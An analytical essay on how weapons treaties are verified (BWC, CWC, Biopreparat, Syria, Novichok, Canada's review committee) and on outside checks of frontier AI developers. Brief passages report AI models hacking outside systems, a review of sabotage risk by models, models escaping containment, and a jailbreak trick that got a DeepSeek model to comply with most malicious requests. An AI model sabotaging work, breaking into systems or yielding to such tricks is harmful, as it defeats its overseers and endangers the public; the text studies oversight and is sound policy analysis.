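The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, a member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can consult that country or ask the UN Security Council to investigate. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto an investigation. One of them was the Soviet Union, which had the largest germ weapons program. Russia made the first complaint to the Council under the treaty in 2022, accusing the United States of military biological work in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation.

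A dispute over Cuba shows how an accusation can go unresolved without inspectors. In May 2002 John Bolton, a senior State Department official, said without offering evidence that Cuba had at least a limited offensive biological research effort. Fidel Castro replied that Cuba's institutes were open to visitors. Leitenberg thinks the UN or another international body should have offered to send experts within a day. An American think tank arranged an informal visit that October, but its group saw only five of the eleven relevant institutes that Cuba itself had listed and missed two with high-containment laboratories. In 2004 Bolton admitted that the intelligence on Cuba was "problematic" but still called the country a threat.

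### The Soviet program

The Soviet Union signed the convention in April 1972 and became one of the three governments that keep its official documents. It had had a military germ weapons program since the 1920s. In 1973 its leaders ordered a large expansion of the program and soon set up Biopreparat, an organization that officially developed vaccines and medicines. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading molecular biologist, had argued that genetic engineering could produce new weapons. By several accounts, he also wanted money for his field, which Stalin's hostility to genetics had badly damaged.

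Tens of thousands of people eventually worked in the Soviet program. Biopreparat's civilian cover was more convincing because it made real medical products. But its scientists also bred antibiotic-resistant germs, and it built a plant in Kazakhstan that could have produced tonnes of anthrax in wartime.

In April 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores into the air, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected an accident at a weapons plant but had no right to inspect the site. Meselson, the Harvard biologist who had argued against germ weapons in 1969, at first found the Soviet explanation plausible, but after the Soviet Union collapsed he led the team that disproved it.

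Outsiders learned the scale of the program from people who left it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. British and American experts then visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, where their hosts denied everything. Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, moved to the United States in 1992.

Alibek later wrote that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he toured former American weapons sites with a Soviet delegation and saw that nobody was making weapons there. Soviet officials still wanted the delegation to report that the Americans were hiding a program. The CIA's forgotten toxin had given those suspicions some support. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former American diplomat, has argued that the FBI also fed Soviet intelligence false reports of a secret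 American germ program.

In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the program had continued, and he banned it. That September Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's biological sites, starting with civilian ones. Western teams visited several former Biopreparat plants in 1993 and 1994. Russian teams visited American and British drug factories in return and said they found suspicious features. The three governments could not agree on rules for visiting military sites, and the effort died out around 1996. Western inspectors never got into Russia's main military germ laboratories.

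The Soviet government's public reason for Biopreparat was a pretext, because the leaders who approved the medical cover knew what it hid. Many of the staff held beliefs closer to drift. They could say at first that their country needed to match American germ weapons and, after Nixon gave those up, that the Americans must be hiding some. That belief may have been sincere, but it doesn't support the leaders' claim to a defensive purpose. The leaders expanded the program just after the United States had stopped its own, never used the treaty's procedures to test their suspicions, and kept the arsenal secret, so it could not have deterred anyone.

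In 1993 Russia's foreign intelligence service published a list of signs of an offensive biological program. They include secret biomedical sites, more vaccine than a country needs in peacetime, and fermenters (tanks for growing microbes) that hold more than 50 litres. Leitenberg observes that the list would always have fitted the Soviet program. It works much less well for small programs. Many ordinary drug factories also have fermenters above the 50-litre threshold.

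### What the Chemical Weapons Convention adds

The Chemical Weapons Convention starts from a similar purpose test. In the text published by the OPCW, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and the "types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Work qualifies as protective only if it is "directly related" to protection. The treaty also bans any military preparations to use chemical weapons, so a member state cannot lawfully act on Banting's wartime argument that a safe defence requires full preparation to attack.

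The strictest rules apply to Schedule 1, a list of chemicals such as sarin and mustard gas that have been weapons or could easily become weapons, and have few other uses. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets out the limits on making them:

| Where | Permitted purposes | Limit | Declarations and inspections? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole country | Research, medicine, drugs, protection | 1 tonne held at any time, and 1 tonne acquired in a year | Yes, for the facilities in the next three rows |
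| Single small-scale facility | The same | Within the national tonne | Yes |
| One other facility | Protection | 10 kg a year | Yes |
| Further facilities | Research, medicine, drugs | 10 kg a year each | Yes |
| Small laboratories | Research, medicine, drugs | Under 100 g a year each | No |

The small laboratories in the last row aren't allowed to do protective work, evidently because the negotiators trusted a protective purpose less than a medical one. A hospital researcher can make 50 grams of a listed chemical without telling the OPCW, but a military researcher who wants the same amount to test a mask has to use a declared site.

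A country that keeps to the one-tonne limit can run tests but can't supply an army for a long war. Russia, by comparison, declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons when it joined the treaty. A tonne of nerve agent could still kill a great many people. The rules also restrict equipment. No reaction vessel at the single small-scale facility may hold more than 100 litres, and the facility's production lines can't run continuously, which makes it harder to convert to large-scale production.

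A government must describe a new facility to the OPCW at least 180 days before it opens. The government forecasts the facility's production before each year begins, and after the year ends it reports what the facility made, used and stored, and why. Inspectors visit and can install monitoring instruments. At the single small-scale facility, their stated aim is to check the declared amounts and the one-tonne limit. At the other declared facilities, they must also check that the amounts are "consistent with needs for the declared purpose".

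### A laboratory that passes and one that fails

Canada's single small-scale facility is at Suffield, a defence research centre in Alberta. OPCW inspectors visited it from 16 to 20 September 2024 and raised no issues of concern, according to the BCDRC, which read their report.

No comparable case of a failure is publicly available, so this example is invented. A country makes nerve agent for protective work at its one extra facility. It forecasts 200 filter tests and 100 detector tests at 10 grams each, plus 1 kilogram for trials of cleaning methods, for a total of 4 kilograms. The country makes that amount and uses all of it, so the facility passes.

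The next year the facility runs the same tests but makes 9 kilograms and stores the extra 5. It is still under the 10-kilogram limit, but the tests account for less than half of what it made. Unless the government can show another protective need, the facility fails the purpose test. In the third year it triples its testing and uses all 12 kilograms it makes. All of the agent now has a defensive use, but the facility has exceeded the 10-kilogram limit. The government should have made the extra agent at its single small-scale facility.

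The third year is easy to judge because inspectors only have to compare two numbers. To judge the second, they have to decide how much testing a country needs, and the government will know more about that than they do. The numerical limit doesn't remove this problem, but it restricts how much a government can gain by exaggerating its needs.

### Syria and Russia

Syria joined the treaty in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. But inspectors kept finding gaps in its declaration, and OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017 and 2018. Bashar al-Assad's government had declared 27 sites, but after it fell in December 2024, the OPCW suspected that more than 100 might have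 been connected to the weapons.

Chlorine isn't on any of the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists, because waterworks and factories need it in huge amounts. A chlorine bomb is illegal only because the treaty also bans any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, and inspectors can't monitor every tank of chlorine.

In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed all the chemical weapons it had declared. Six months later, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. The poison was a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret and that Russia had never declared. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

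Using a Novichok as a weapon was already illegal, but the agents were not on Schedule 1, so its limits and reporting rules did not apply to them. Members amended the list in 2019, for the first time since the treaty took effect. The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022) says that they added three families of chemicals and one individual chemical, which brought known Novichok agents under the rules. After the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned in August 2020, the OPCW found that the substance in his blood resembled the newly listed chemicals but was not on the list. Chemists can alter a molecule faster than nearly 200 governments can amend a treaty, so the purpose test has to cover unlisted chemicals.

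Under the treaty, any member that suspects another of cheating can demand an inspection at short notice, anywhere in the other's territory. No member is known to have done this. Even if inspectors searched the right building, they might find nothing, because an assassination takes so little poison.

### Canada's review committee

Canada has added its own check, which covers biological as well as chemical defence work. In 1988, after public criticism of the secrecy around this work, the defence minister asked William Barton, a former disarmament negotiator, to review it. Barton recommended an independent committee, and the Biological and Chemical Defence Review Committee (BCDRC) began work in 1990. In *Canada and Chemical Weapons* (1995), Science for Peace said it knew of no other committee like it in the world.

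The committee has three scientists, usually a chemist, a microbiologist, and a toxicologist or neuroscientist. Scientific societies nominate candidates, and the chair appoints new members from among them. According to the *Summative Evaluation of the Biological and Chemical Defence Review Committee Contribution Agreement* (2009), by the defence ministry's own Chief Review Services, the committee then cost $100,000 a year. It publishes its reports without needing the ministry's approval, and the ministry's replies to its recommendations are also public.

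The BCDRC has fairly wide access. At Suffield in May 2025, members inspected selected stocks of germs, toxins and chemicals, reviewed contracts with outside researchers, heard a classified briefing on threats and met separately with safety officers. The committee also receives descriptions, budgets and progress reports for current projects, and three senior officials certified in writing that those projects complied with defence policy. The committee concluded that there was "no covertness or duplicity" in the program.

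On its visits, the committee sometimes learns about problems that the paperwork leaves out. In 2025 employees told it that a mailroom worker had opened an old envelope the previous November and white powder had spilled out. The powder was a harmless prop from an old exercise, but the centre's joint safety committee had not received the incident report because mailroom staff answered to a manager in Ottawa. In 2023 the visiting committee found that employees had lost confidence in the safety of their laboratories, and the head of the research agency then suspended or restricted some of the chemical work until a review was complete.

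The committee can recommend changes but can't order them. In 2014 it urged the ministry to replace Suffield's high-containment laboratories quickly. That recommendation is still open, and the new building is due to be fully working in May 2032. The committee first raised Suffield's need for reliable emergency medical support in 2016, and nine years later the parties still had not signed an agreement on it.

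The committee also could not easily detect a program that the ministry wanted to hide, because it depends on the ministry for its list of projects. Its mandate covers only the defence ministry and the armed forces, so it would not review a project run by an intelligence agency, like the CIA's Clear Vision. Most of its 2025 report concerns safety, buildings and training, with little detail on how the committee judged whether individual projects were defensive. Science for Peace noted more openness than before, but complained that the retired general who escorted the members usually defended the ministry. The committee's executive officer today is a retired brigadier-general.

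The Biological and Chemical Defence Review Committee (1998) also found no sign of covertness and no evidence of offensive work. We would expect findings to stay the same for decades if the program were honest, but also if reviewers saw only what their hosts showed them. Chief Review Services concluded, mainly from how few people had asked about the program, that the public had little concern about it, and decided that a survey would cost too much. People who didn't ask may have trusted the program or never heard of it.

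Still, the committee makes it easier to notice when a program drifts from its defensive purpose, because officials must explain their projects every year to outsiders who can compare the answers with the previous year's. Sweden's parliament did not scrutinize the country's research on protection against nuclear weapons this closely.

### The inspection protocol that failed in 2001

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent more than six years negotiating a binding protocol that would have added inspections to the treaty. The 2001 draft would have required governments to declare their defensive programs, high-containment laboratories and certain factories. A new organization would have visited some of these sites at random and investigated suspected violations.

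On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected both the draft and the approach behind it. He argued that the draft would not help catch cheats and that inspectors might expose defence and trade secrets. The talks required everyone's agreement, so they stopped. Weeks later, the press revealed the secret American threat assessments, which made the concern about defence secrets look more self-interested.

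The argument that a government could hide a biological weapons program is strong. Koblentz cites an American government estimate that a simple plant for growing weapons germs would cost $10 million, compared with tens of millions for a nerve agent plant and hundreds of millions for a plant that makes material for nuclear bombs. A ceiling like the one-tonne limit would also be of little use. Koblentz cites a World Health Organization estimate that 50 kilograms of anthrax could cause 200,000 casualties in a medium-sized city, and a laboratory can grow a large stock from a very small one. Staff can sterilize the equipment before inspectors arrive, and a report that finds no violation might then protect a government that is breaking the treaty.

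Supporters replied that inspections can be useful even if they aren't certain to catch a cheat. A government that cheats would have to make false declarations, keep them consistent for years and repeat them to experts on site. In 1993 an American military intelligence centre compared weapons plants with legitimate plants on forty features, such as air pressure, waste treatment and the position of refrigerated bunkers. Leitenberg thinks these features distinguished the two kinds of plant reasonably well.

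UN inspectors who went to Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War found that it had imported far more nutrients for growing bacteria than its hospitals could use, and in July 1995 Iraq admitted to an offensive biological weapons program. This shows that inspectors can track supplies for growing bacteria much as they track uranium. But getting the admission took four years, with powers that Iraq had accepted only after losing a war and that no government would grant voluntarily.

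The American objection to the protocol therefore seems right about a small hidden laboratory but much weaker about a program as large as Biopreparat. Neither side emphasized that the protocol might also have helped with gradual drift in a laboratory's purpose. Officials who had to declare that purpose every year would have had more reason to notice when it changed.

### The talks in 2026

In 2022 members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, and verification returned to the agenda after 21 years. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that by the end of the group's August 2026 meeting in Geneva, delegates had agreed on 93.5 percent of a draft report, either formally or in informal talks. But none of it is binding until every member accepts the whole text.

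Members had not settled the hardest questions. The United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passages on verification. Russia and Iran had raised objections in recent sessions, and Russia wanted its proposal for declarations about military laboratories overseas considered in the text. Members also disagreed over export controls. The chairman noted reports that AI had designed viruses not previously seen in nature, which would make any fixed list of dangerous germs outdated sooner.

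The last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to the United Nations' *Session Program* (2026), and a review conference follows in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Even an agreement would not bring inspectors soon, because the draft's main step on verification is to set up another group to discuss the options. CBW Events reports that some delegates already wonder whether a different forum would work better, and it suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol. That treaty bans only the use of germ weapons, so investigators could examine an attack but not a laboratory that claimed to be defensive.

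## Outside checks on AI developers' justifications

No treaty limits the training of AI models or lets inspectors ask what a model is for, whereas chemical weapons inspectors can ask what a kilogram of nerve agent is for. Outsiders rely instead on state laws, a European code, a trust inside one company, invited evaluators and a voluntary accord with the White House. The strength of each check depends on who exercises it, what they can see and stop, and whether the developer can change it without anyone else's agreement.

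Most of these checks test whether a company follows its safety procedures. Checking the worse-actor argument would require finding out whether a less careful rival is still close and whether the developer is still the more careful of the two.

### Laws in California, New York and Europe

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. They must also report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

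SB 53 gives nobody the power to block a model, and each company writes the framework it must follow. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and the law did not prevent this because it doesn't require developers to make such a promise. Still, the law's requirement that companies publish changes to their frameworks has some value. In 1956, American officials dropped the retaliation-only rule for gas and germs in a secret paper, so the public had no chance to object.

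New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, creates a state office to oversee them, and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 also prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the law closer to California's.

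The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further. Companies that sign it give the European Commission's AI Office their full safety frameworks and a report on each of their most capable models. They must also bring in independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. But following the code is one way to comply with the EU's AI Act, which binds everyone who sells in Europe. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide revenue and order a model off the European market.

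That power can stop sales in Europe, but a company could leave that market and go on training the model elsewhere. Companies that sign the code also set their own criteria for acceptable risk, although they have to justify them to the AI Office.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to keep the company to its mission when investors might prefer otherwise. The trustees elect a majority of the board and may not directly hold Anthropic stock. Fortune reported in October 2026 that a company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else.

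The trust is better placed than any regulator to ask whether Anthropic should still exist. Its trustees could elect directors who doubt that it should, and those directors could replace the chief executive. The directors could also order a much broader outside review than Anthropic's safety framework requires, so the trust's power over external review is mostly indirect.

It also has weaknesses. The trustees depend on the company for most of what they know. Under the 2023 design, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and Fortune reports that those powers can still be amended. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, so a director who votes to stop training must now face public investors as well.

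A board's formal powers can be weak in practice, as they were at OpenAI. In November 2023 the directors of its controlling nonprofit fired Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees, many of whom held shares they hoped to sell, threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had fired him left the board.

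### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting in embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access. His example was METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Amodei writes that the company had begun working with such evaluators by the end of November.

Their job is to check that the company keeps its safety commitments, to report incidents and to help assess training methods as well as finished models. Someone who tests only the finished model can't tell whether staff skipped a precaution during training or used the model for research before a promised waiting period ended. Amodei therefore calls embedded evaluation the key step in verifying any promise to slow down.

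The arrangement is at most a few months old, so there has been little time for findings. They might resemble those of an earlier review, in which METR examined Anthropic's report on whether its models might sabotage the company's work. In that October 2025 review, METR agreed that the risk was very low but disagreed with parts of the argument.

Karpf expects little from embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside large banks, but Karpf points out that banks accept supervisors only because the law requires it. He also asks who will pay the evaluators. If Anthropic's backers pay them as much as its engineers earn, he argues, they will depend on the people they are checking, and if they earn a fifth as much, they will soon apply for jobs at Anthropic. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's misleading accounts. He also quotes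 the writer SE Gyges, who says that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

The last point is the most serious, because the company can end the arrangement just when the evaluators find a problem that is expensive to fix. The pay problem also exists in banking, where supervisors often leave to work for banks. Even with legal authority, supervisors can fail to get results. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had identified weaknesses but failed to make the bank fix them quickly enough.

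An evaluator without the power to stop anything can still publish its findings, so its value as a check depends largely on whether Anthropic can delay or edit a critical report. Canada's review committee for chemical and biological defence also can't give orders, but it publishes without the ministry's approval.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. They were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

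1. internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, including whether they break into other systems;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

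The original text set no deadlines, but the administration's AI task force announced some after meeting the companies on 3 December. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and publish a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The commitment on the last layer, the board committee, is also soft. The companies only "will aim to have" the committee meet by the end of January to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

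The auditors will answer to the companies that hire them. The government's role is also awkward, because one of the task force's vice chairs, Emil Michael, negotiated for the Defense Department in its dispute with Anthropic. He wants fewer limits on military use, so he may not be the best person to judge whether a company's limits are strict enough.

The accord extends outside review to companies that had not volunteered for it, and once a company has hired an auditor, dismissing that auditor will be embarrassing. The accord could also become the basis for a law, a possibility mentioned in its text.

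### Amodei's five principles for a law

In his November essay Amodei proposed a federal law for companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarizes its five principles:

1. **Risk assessment.** Developers would assess a frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, as well as before release, and disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** The government or licensed outsiders would test models, with the power to block both release and internal training.
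3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer would have to admit them.
4. **A speed limit.** Developers would have to wait, for 60 to 90 days in Amodei's proposal, before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one.
5. **Pacing.** Once models reached certain levels of capability, developers could not train or release them without matching gains in safety and security.

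The second and fifth would change most. No American check described so far lets an outsider stop a company from training a model. A law would also remove much of the excuse in the competitor clauses, because a developer could no longer say that its American rivals would go ahead without safeguards, though it could still say this about Chinese rivals.

Amodei also wants states to remain free to go further than the federal rules in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed those rules. Mowshowitz agrees with both, and adds that liability is not enough on its own. Courts act only after the damage is done, and a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

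### The leading company and its referee

In September, before the five principles appeared, Karpf objected mainly that an industry should not shape its own regulation. He argued that Anthropic was asking the government to require practices the company had already adopted. He added that the Federal Trade Commission could enforce existing law much more aggressively without waiting for Anthropic's advice.

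A common slowdown can suit the leader because it keeps everyone in the same order. But capability thresholds would bind the leader first, since its models would reach them first. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Amodei himself warned in November against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves. All regulated companies lobby over the rules, so what Anthropic requested when it had to write an actual bill is more informative than the fact that it lobbied.

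In a June 2026 essay, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing of advanced models (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the draft let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent and involved more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court first.

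Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. He finds the draft much weaker in two respects:

- Evaluators could certify themselves, with no licence. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the least bothersome audits at the lowest price.
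- The court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. It had to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public, but the draft did not tell it to consider the harm from leaving the model available. This was the complaint of Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode.

The draft would also have overridden the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, while giving the Commerce Department no power to set stricter standards later. Hashim grants that its provisions on company security, on models that escape containment and on automated AI research improved on the rival bill. He thinks the rest reflects Anthropic's wish for protection from the executive branch, which had recently targeted it. That fear was reasonable after the supply chain designation, but the draft also shows why the regulated company shouldn't write the rule, because a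 clause that shields Anthropic from unfair officials also prevents fair officials from regulating every other developer.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered that congressional offices had asked to see the company's ideas written as legislation and that the draft left out some things the company wanted. He conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company circulates a bill to show what it is asking for, so a weak draft makes an even weaker law more likely.

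Six weeks after the leak, Amodei proposed licensed testers who could block training, and federal rules that states could exceed. Public criticism probably helped bring this about, and the midterm elections may have too. The elections gave the Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January and made a strict bill more likely to pass, though Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and could veto one. The November principles do not yet have binding language, as the October draft did. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes them as a pitch for legislation, and the details that critics attacked in October are still to be written.

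### What staff can do

Employees see more of a developer's work than any outsider does. If an employee's job includes assessing or managing the most serious risks, SB 53 forbids a large developer to punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public or a violation of the law. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report inside the company. The protection is narrow. For example, a researcher who concluded that the company's rivals had become just as careful, and that its reason for racing no longer applied, would have no violation to report.

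Until May 2024, even people who had left OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned if they criticized it. The company dropped those terms after the press revealed them. The next month, thirteen current and former employees of leading developers signed an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. Security officers at Los Alamos had similarly forbidden Rotblat to tell colleagues why he was leaving.

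Warnings can fail even when they aren't secret. Basu recounts a New York Times report from 29 September 2026, the day of the White House ceremony, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The staff who saw the problem couldn't stop the work.

Open letters have had mixed results too. In February 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed one asking their companies to hold to the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons that Anthropic was defending. Within about a day, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Defense Department. By December, employees of frontier developers had written another open letter, which Mowshowitz links to the question of what pacing the frontier should mean. Google staff who objected to Project Maven in 2018 got the company to give up a contract, but a company would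 find it much harder to give up a model that earns most of its income.

Resigning is the strongest protest one employee can make, but someone who resigns can no longer see what the company is doing. In October, Hashim's newsletter quoted the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio advising people who put safety first to leave frontier companies. Someone who stays can reply, as Williams's chemist George might have, that a less scrupulous person would take the job. This worse-actor argument makes staff a weaker check on the company, because each careful employee has the same reason to stay that the company has to continue.

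### China, and how to verify a limit on training

The worse-actor argument now relies heavily on the example of China, where no American auditor can go. In September 2026 the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his November essay. Each government would learn only what the other chose to tell it, but regular reports would give each country some evidence of how the other's developers handle accidents.

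An agreement to limit training would need much more. Computing power is the easiest thing to check. If the limit were 10^26 operations, the figure in SB 53's definition of a frontier model, reaching it in 90 days would take about 32,000 modern chips, assuming each can perform about 10^15 operations a second and runs at 40% of that during training. With their cooling, the chips would draw some 45 megawatts. A site of that size is hard to hide from satellites, and inspectors could compare the number of chips delivered with the number they found, much as the IAEA did with South Africa's uranium records.

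The same chips can train a new model or run an old one for customers, so counting them doesn't show how they were used. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was working on. The developer would keep records of its training runs, and inspectors would check whether the snapshots from a sample of chips matched those records. Governments would also have to track chip sales so that nobody could build up a secret stock.

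A fixed limit would become less effective over time. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of language ability to roughly a third each year. At that rate, about 3,600 chips could do the same work after two years, which would make a hidden site plausible. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit, as members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had to add Novichok agents to their list.

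Amodei's speed limit would be even harder to verify abroad, because it concerns which model a company's researchers use, and a data centre looks the same from outside whether they use the old model or the new one. Checking it would require something like embedded evaluators in Beijing and San Francisco, which neither the Chinese nor the US government seems close to accepting.

### Is there still a worse actor?

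The table sets out the answers for each check.

| Check | Who holds it | What they can see | What they can stop | Can the developer change it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California officials | Published frameworks, incident reports, risk summaries | Nothing directly; fines up to $1 million | It can rewrite its framework, with reasons |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | New York officials | Much the same, with faster incident reports | Nothing directly; fines up to $3 million | Much the same |
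| EU code and AI Act | European Commission | Full frameworks and model reports | Sales in Europe | It can refuse the code but not the law |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustees | Mostly what Anthropic tells them | Anything, through the directors they elect | Not management alone, but the trust's powers are open to amendment |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders whom Anthropic admits | Models, training and daily work | Nothing | Yes |
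| White House Accord | Hired auditors and board committees | What the company shows them | Nothing by law | Yes |
| Staff | Employees | Their own part of the work | A project, if enough of them refuse | It can restrict what they see |
| US-China hotline | The two governments | What the other side reports | Nothing | No |

Almost all of these checks examine safety procedures. Only the trust has both the standing to ask whether Anthropic's justification still holds and the power to act on the answer, but it is not required to ask. Anthropic's safety framework sometimes requires a comparison with competitors, which comes close to examining the justification, but Anthropic writes that comparison itself.

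Some evidence about rivals comes from bodies with no authority over the developers' decisions. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, tested models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. This supports the claim that a less careful rival existed, at least in preventing misuse. It doesn't show that DeepSeek would have moved as fast if American companies had slowed down. The Commerce Department also promotes American companies, so it has an interest in the result.

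The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, has outside experts grade AI developers on safety. In July 2025 Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+, ahead of OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C−. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI as capable as people. Saunders wants racers to adopt principles that would reveal whether they are right to race or deluding themselves. These grades are a crude version of such a test, and Anthropic's result was mixed. The difference between a C+ and a C is probably too small to support the worse-actor argument, which requires the better developer to be better by a wide margin.
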